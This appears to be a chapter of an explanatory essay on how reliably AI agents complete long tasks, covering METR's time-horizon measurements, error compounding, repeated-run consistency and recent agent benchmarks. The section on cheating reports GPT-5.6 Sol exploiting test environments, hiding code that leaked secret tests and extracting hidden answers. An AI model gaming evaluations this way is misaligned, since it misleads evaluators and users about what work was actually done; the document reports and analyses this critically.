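The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs and part of it in three more. All nine successes were on the four tasks at the top of the table.

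In one run, GPT-4-delegate took more than a hundred actions in the phishing task. Its instructions to a helper left out the target's university, so the helper researched a different person with the same name. The agent then used this research in its email. It later got stuck on a website, repeatedly clicking the wrong element. The early mistake was the same as in the Auto-GPT run about flowers, where GPT-4 failed to pass on something its helper needed.

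Claude made a different mistake when it had to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a failure. It guessed where the scaffold was stored instead of checking. It then tested its work by issuing a command to stop the scaffold, which would have shut down the agent if the real scaffold had been on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties. One agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a loop of repeated actions. An agent in such a loop keeps choosing the same action even though its prompt contains several records of that action failing. The agents recovered best when they received an informative error message, which fits the evidence that models revise well when given external feedback.

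Some of the loops may have been avoidable. The researchers set the temperature to zero and acknowledge that a small change to it could make a difference. They also ran each agent only once on each task. But the failures on the eight harder tasks were too varied for any single fix to have removed them all.

METR's view of what agents lacked was much the same two years later. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

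### How METR measures a time horizon

A result such as 9 out of 48 is hard to compare with later ones because it depends so much on which tasks were chosen. METR therefore started to measure tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

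METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. It then runs an agent six times on each task, with a limit on time and text, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers also check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

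The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that it depends on the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose the horizon is 3.5 minutes and b is 1. The agent then has a 33% chance on a seven-minute task and a 9% chance on one of 35 minutes. The 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter.

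The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

Nearly all the tasks are in the three technical fields, and they have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most of Auto-GPT's errands would not meet these conditions, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields.

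### From minutes to hours

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table combines some of them with later results:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
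| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

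The three GPT-4-class models all have horizons of a few minutes, even though GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4. Horizons have since grown from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, a 270-fold increase, or about eight doublings in three years. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

GPT-4's figure is less precise than it looks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the March 2023 version had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, so Turbo's estimate has since fallen by more than half. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to expect large changes in horizons this short. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming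 that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes.

This means a small improvement in ability can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes much more. The jump from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table therefore probably exaggerates how much better the newer model was. This effect can't explain the later rise from one hour to many hours.

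The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the trend.

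None of these corrections would raise GPT-4's horizon from minutes to hours, but they matter more for the most recent models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, using estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its model of the data had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The January figures in the table predate that correction, so the 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 may be closer to 4.3.

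### Was the model or the scaffold the limit?

In 2023, some people blamed GPT-4 for Auto-GPT's failures, arguing that a capable model would manage even with a crude scaffold, while others blamed the scaffold. A third suggestion was that an agent needs a model trained to work in an agent loop, much as GPT-3 needed further training before it became a good chatbot.

METR's 2023 test allows a small comparison of two GPT-4 agents with different scaffolds. Kinniment and colleagues did not name the agents in their results table, but the tools mentioned in the run descriptions make it fairly clear which was which. GPT-4-simple completed two of the twelve tasks, and GPT-4-delegate, which had a browser and helpers, completed four. The extra two were the BBC and Wikipedia tasks, where a browser is an obvious advantage. Neither agent completed any of the eight harder tasks.

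Changing the model made at least as much difference. With nearly the same scaffold, the pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task and the released version completed four. The released version had received more training to be helpful and harmless, none of it aimed at these tasks. It also had room for a longer prompt, which may account for part of the gap. Each task was run only once, so both comparisons are weak evidence. Kinniment and colleagues thought, from their wider experience, that scaffolds and prompts had a significant effect.

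The time horizons allow a better comparison, because METR moved its tests from one software system to another and ran five models on the same tasks in both:

| Model | Horizon in METR's old system | Horizon in its new system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
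| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often in the old system, which METR took as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. For GPT-4o the difference is a factor of about 1.5, while replacing it with Claude Opus 4.5 in the new system increased the horizon by a factor of 45.

Both set-ups were competent, so comparing them doesn't measure how much damage a bad scaffold can do. BabyAGI's failure to pass on earlier results, for example, would have hampered any model. METR also chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model and makes adjustments when the agent fails for trivial reasons. Although a poor scaffold can hold back a good model, a good scaffold could not have got GPT-4 through a day's work.

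Later agents did not need an elaborate scaffold either, which supports the view that a capable model can work with a simple one. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, as GPT-4-simple did in 2023.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. These are largely the abilities that Auto-GPT's designers assumed GPT-4 already had. The suggestion about training has also held up well, since many of the recent gains in coding and maths have come from reinforcement learning. Training a model to work in a loop builds into it some of what users once tried to put into the scaffold.

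### When an agent cheats on the test

The figures have become fragile. In June, METR (2026) published its most recent detailed measurement of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported three different horizons from the same runs.

Sol cheated on some of the tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, but notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

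| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It solves one honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 25% if those six attempts are left out. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve falls to 50%. If the success rate is still 70% on the longest tasks, METR has to estimate the horizon by extending the curve beyond the tasks it has.

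Each rule has a different fault. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it didn't solve honestly. Leaving the runs out introduces a bias if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

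METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of Sol's abilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment fits the lowest of the three figures, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6.

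The first rule is the right one for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, because an agent that has only found a way to pass the tests has not delivered the working program the user asked for. But the standard score depends on how well METR catches cheating. An agent that hid its shortcuts better would get a longer horizon without doing more of the work.

The episode also gives a reason to doubt that an external verifier can fully make up for a model's poor judgement of itself. Stroebl and colleagues had found that weak tests let through faulty programs from models that weren't trying to game them, whereas Sol went looking for the tests.

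### Tasks that no program can score

In 2025, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score. A program may pass every test and still be useless to its project. METR's newer evaluations therefore include work that calls for more judgement.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published these on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities kept growing exponentially.

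Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is close to the work that Auto-GPT's users had in mind. The person who sets the goal understands it clearly, but the agent has no test for checking whether it has succeeded. Such work also gives developers little to train on, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers. However, the judgments of METR's researchers are not comparable with the time horizons. METR's staff set a demanding standard, and a competent design may still not be one that an experienced team wants to use.

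### Agents at work inside AI companies

The companies that build the models also use them in their own research, on tasks from real projects. Two of these companies have released enough information to show how much of this work the agents do alone.

In September, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers had used coding agents since January. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers rarely used the agents for high-level planning. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

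An intervention might be a small clarification or save the whole task, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Either way, a success with an intervention is weak evidence of autonomy, because someone had to notice that the agent needed help, and an unattended agent would have carried on without it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

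| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October figures at the middle of each range, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. That is about a fifth of the 11.3 hours METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two points are weak support for a curve, but the result is clearly lower than METR's.

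Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI define human time differently. METR's professionals were new to the projects, whereas OpenAI's researchers know theirs. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours and a team member two would count as ten hours at METR and two at OpenAI. Real tasks can also be ambiguous or depend on faulty tools, and METR tries to remove such problems from its task set.

The choice of tasks, however, may hide some of the agents' improvement. Researchers decide what to give the agents, and presumably they hold back work they expect an agent to get wrong. As they gain confidence, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI's figures come from its own observations, without a controlled comparison.

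Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is too large to be explained by differences in how quickly people work. After allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, he estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart, extended to the latest models, implies tasks 41 times as long as he found at Google and 33 times as long as at OpenAI. He accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

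His comparison depends on that extension because METR had no reliable measurements for the latest models. He predicted their horizons from their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR's own measurements is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. A tenfold difference in human speed would account for most of that gap. Naam has a stronger case when he argues that METR's hours should not be read as hours of ordinary company work.

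The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varies widely with the kind of work. They succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An average across these tasks would be a poor guide for deciding what to leave to an agent.

Anthropic has released less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarised METR's eleven-week study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Most of the benefit came from people using the models as research assistants,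 and human researchers remained in control. METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Even on METR's reading, productivity can rise a lot while agents still need someone to choose the work and check the results.

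## How do small error rates add up over long tasks and repeated runs?

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most of its long tasks. People usually associate this argument with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of language models. Suppose a model has the same chance e of making a mistake at every step, its mistakes are independent of each other, and it can't undo any of them. Its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is then

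(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task almost never. LeCun made this argument about the tokens of a long answer, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions.

An agent that can repair its mistakes succeeds much more often. If it makes a mistake on one step in 100, but checks every step and fixes nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

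| Mistakes caught and fixed | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and any uncorrected mistake fails the task, catching and fixing nine mistakes in ten adds 9 points to the success rate on a ten-step task and 54 points on a 100-step task. This lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Poor self-evaluation may be tolerable on short tasks, but on long ones, the agent's ability to catch its own mistakes largely determines whether it finishes.

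### Harmful checks and clustered mistakes

The 90% figure holds only if the check never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 1% of them, each step ends up right 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.009 = 98.9% of the time, and the agent completes 100 steps 33% of the time, which is worse than with no check. The check helps only if it spoils fewer than about one correct step in 110.

When GPT-4 reviewed its own maths answers, it made at least 4.2% of the right ones wrong. An agent that did the same harm when checking each step would complete about 1% of its 100-step tasks. The calculation assumes that the agent can still fix any mistake it notices, but it can't fix an email it has already sent.

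The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and dropping that assumption can raise or lower the result. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99% per step. But it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent, because its mistakes cluster in tasks it would have failed anyway.

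Clustered errors are harmful when a design relies on backups, because backups with the same blind spots miss the same mistakes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and warn against just multiplying the reliabilities of the parts. Auto-GPT's helpers were of this kind, since they were calls to a language model from the same family as the main agent's.

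So LeCun's formula is a fair warning about an agent that can't correct its mistakes, but it doesn't prove that long outputs must fail. Reasoning models, at least, can usually recover from mistakes inserted on purpose.

### Ord's half-life

The formula needs a number of steps, and most tasks don't divide into steps in any obvious way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring a task by the time a person needs for it, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard rate. The agent's success rate then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

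probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also determines the horizon at every other success rate. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.322 times (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) as long as those it completes half the time. For 90% success, the tasks have to be about a seventh as long, and for 99%, about a seventieth. With a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 68 seconds, and 99% of the time on tasks that take about three seconds.

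Ord tested the idea on the results METR published in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise in the data. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve while using one parameter per agent instead of two, though he did not formally compare the fits.

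If the model is right that agents fail at a constant rate, this suggests that tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord took the constant rate as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant half-life predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% on tasks of 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggests that the testers differed in ability. Even if each person has a constant failure rate, a mixed group's average success rate falls more slowly, because the strongest members still succeed on tasks that everyone else fails.

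### Why Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit

Ord's half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5, a newer language model, much worse. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, less than a third of what Ord's model implies. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Under Ord's model, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, but METR's interval for the 50% horizon on its newer tasks starts at 2.8 hours.

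METR's logistic curve, drawn through the same two points, can be compared with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes:

| Success rate | Length of task under a half-life | Length of task on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The lower two rows are extrapolations, and the seven-second figure is too unreliable to use for planning. But the curves differ most at the high success rates that an unattended agent needs, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task one can safely hand over.

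Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain the mismatch, as Ord had noted in a footnote. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 20 minutes on the hardest 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the rest. On 26-minute tasks, it would fail more than half of the hard ones and few of the others, succeeding 80% of the time overall. On tasks of 4 hours 51 minutes, it would fail practically all of the hard ones and about 29% of the others, succeeding 50% of the time. This made-up mix reproduces both of METR's figures almost exactly, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant over time.

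Other researchers have interpreted the flat curve differently. They fitted curves in which the failure rate can change during a task, and concluded that it falls as the agent gets further. Ord came to agree in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao, 2026). Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that the curve cannot support either conclusion. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mix of constant rates produces the same logistic curve. Rates that rise during a task can also produce it.

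Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task four times in a row as to complete a four-hour task of the same difficulty once, because both require four hours without a failure. Requiring four successes should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every task length.

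An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, found that the horizon for four successes in METR's data is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than a mix of half-lives allows. Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded in all of its runs of a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

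Some of this agreement might come from faults shared by runs that METR launched together, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. In the newer data, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human times.

That leaves two main explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, or the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to its difficulty, so that a model always fails some short tasks and always completes some long ones. Zhao thinks only experiments that observe the same task at several lengths can decide between them. The second explanation would weaken the compounding argument, because an agent that fails a task every time is missing some ability, and making fewer random slips would not help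 it.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad, because it lacks a fact, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. METR's tasks mix all three causes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution mistakes by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the plan. It argues that when a model can do a simple task but fails a longer version of it, the cause is mistakes in execution, not an inability to reason.

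Small gains in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like slowing progress because it is less than one percentage point, yet it allows tasks ten times as long. This may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

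Because small error rates add up, errors on easy steps also matter a great deal, though most benchmarks test hard ones. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) introduces a set of 544 elementary questions that instead tests whether a model can answer each one, and slight variations of it, correctly every time. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

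Sinha and colleagues also found that mistakes are not independent. A model became more likely to make a mistake when its prompt contained its own mistakes from earlier turns. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, added to the ordinary difficulty of working with a long prompt. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering were less prone and could also execute much longer tasks in a single turn.

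Suppose self-conditioning raises a model's error rate from 1% per step to 5% after its first mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But it now averages about 2.5 mistakes per 100 steps, instead of the one it would average at a constant 1%. An agent that relies on repairing its mistakes therefore has more to repair, and has to do so while its output is less reliable.

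This is a serious problem for a scaffold like Auto-GPT's, which puts the model's earlier replies into each new prompt. It would also help explain why the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested got stuck in loops. A scaffold could delete the failed attempts, but then a model with no other memory may repeat its mistakes. Reflexion's short notes on failed attempts look like a reasonable compromise, at least where an external check can show the model that an attempt failed.

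Only the reasoning models resisted self-conditioning, and GPT-4-class models lack reasoning training. Making a model larger did not help, so a larger GPT-4 without that training would probably have had the same weakness.

### Succeeding every time

A person who hands a weekly chore to an agent needs it to succeed every week, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. For example, two agents could both succeed in 60% of their attempts, but one has a 60% chance on every task, while the other always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest.

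| | Solves a 60% share of every task's attempts | Always solves the same 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in 8 attempts (pass@8) | 99.9% | 60% |
| Success in all 8 attempts (pass^8) | 1.7% | 60% |

The second agent is far more useful to someone who won't be watching it, because after a trial run they know which tasks to give it. The first agent is more useful when an external verifier can pick out the successes, because it will solve nearly anything within eight attempts.

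The last row is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure together with a test of customer service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent talks to it, follows the company's written policy and uses tools that can change the company's records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct state, so an agent that leaves the wrong booking in place fails, however polite the conversation was.

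A tester can estimate pass^k from more than k attempts per task. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates for all the tasks.

GPT-4o, one of the best models for such work in mid-2024, solved fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part of the test, it solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks in all of eight attempts. A shop using such an agent for recurring customer requests would have seen more than three quarters of them fail at least once in eight attempts. Though dated, these results are among the clearest evidence on whether a GPT-4-class agent could work unattended.

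### Reliability over two years of models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. It draws its definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to limit failures, and uses twelve measures across four dimensions.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
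|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on only one of the two benchmarks |
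| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke the fewest rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. The errors had made agents look worse calibrated than they were.

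Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability also rose less than their accuracy.

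On one measure of consistency, an agent scores (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task scores 0.04, while one that always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. In tests, agents tended to use similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order.

The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model that allows it. Results still varied, because small numerical differences in how servers process a request can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In a long task, one different choice early on can change the agent's later steps, so a model may not repeat its success even at temperature zero.

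The flat trend in overall reliability probably overstates the problem somewhat. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores had little room to rise. An agent that fails a task every time also gets a perfect consistency score for it, so its consistency falls when it starts to solve the task sometimes, even though it has improved.

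This may also partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more. They tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might give different results.

The gap between what agents can do once and what they do every time does not depend on how the overall score is calculated. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the gap's importance depends on who sees the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

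### Everyday tasks in late 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test of repeated runs. Its 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million requests that people made to personal AI assistants. Each task comes with a realistic, untidy workspace, typically of nearly 200 files. In one task, the agent has to choose a dinner-party restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one candidate as open, but according to an email, a private party has booked it for that evening.

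Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each time. In November 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. The scaffold mattered little on average. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds, compared with 18.8% to 62.5% across models.

Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reported similar figures from MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The last column of the table gives the rate at which an agent would succeed every time if it had the same chance on every task:

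| | One attempt | At least one success | Success every time | Every time, if all tasks had equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, 3 attempts | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 24% |
| Average of all ShellBench agents, 3 attempts | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% | 9% |
| Best agent on MacAgentBench, 4 attempts | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% | 30% |

These agents fall between the two imaginary ones. Astra passed about half of the tasks every time, a quarter never, and the remaining quarter some of the time. Based on the three ShellBench figures, Astra's next attempt at the same task succeeds about 86% of the time after a success and about 23% of the time after a failure. A user who sees an agent succeed once on a chore like these and then leaves it unsupervised should expect the next attempt to fail about one time in seven.

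The 23% also limits how much an agent can gain by trying again. If failures were independent, a second attempt would succeed 62.5% of the time, as often as the first. But on some tasks, nearly all the agents failed in the same way. One such task required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 422 of 531 attempts left it uncovered or didn't mention it.

An agent passes a ShellBench task only if it meets every criterion, and a task has about eight, so small lapses add up within a single answer. In the dinner task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice, and many users would have been happy with those answers.

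The grading is also inconsistent. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it both passed and failed six of them. Some of Astra's apparent inconsistency must therefore come from the grader. The grader can't explain all of it, because the best agent on MacAgentBench also solved many tasks in some attempts and not in others, and that benchmark grades with a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same result.

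The scaffold made more difference on MacAgentBench than on ShellBench. OpenClaw, which both tests included, comes with ready-made recipes for common chores, such as adding a reminder with one typed command. On tasks with a matching recipe, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an agent that worked from screenshots. On tasks without a recipe, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than with screenshots alone. A recipe shortens a task by replacing a series of clicks, any of which could go wrong, with a tested step, but someone has to anticipate the chore and write the recipe in advance.

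## Can an agent tell whether it has done the job?

In Auto-GPT's continuous mode, GPT-4 decided when a task was complete. Anyone who runs an agent unsupervised still relies on this kind of judgement, either to end the run or to flag results that need checking.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

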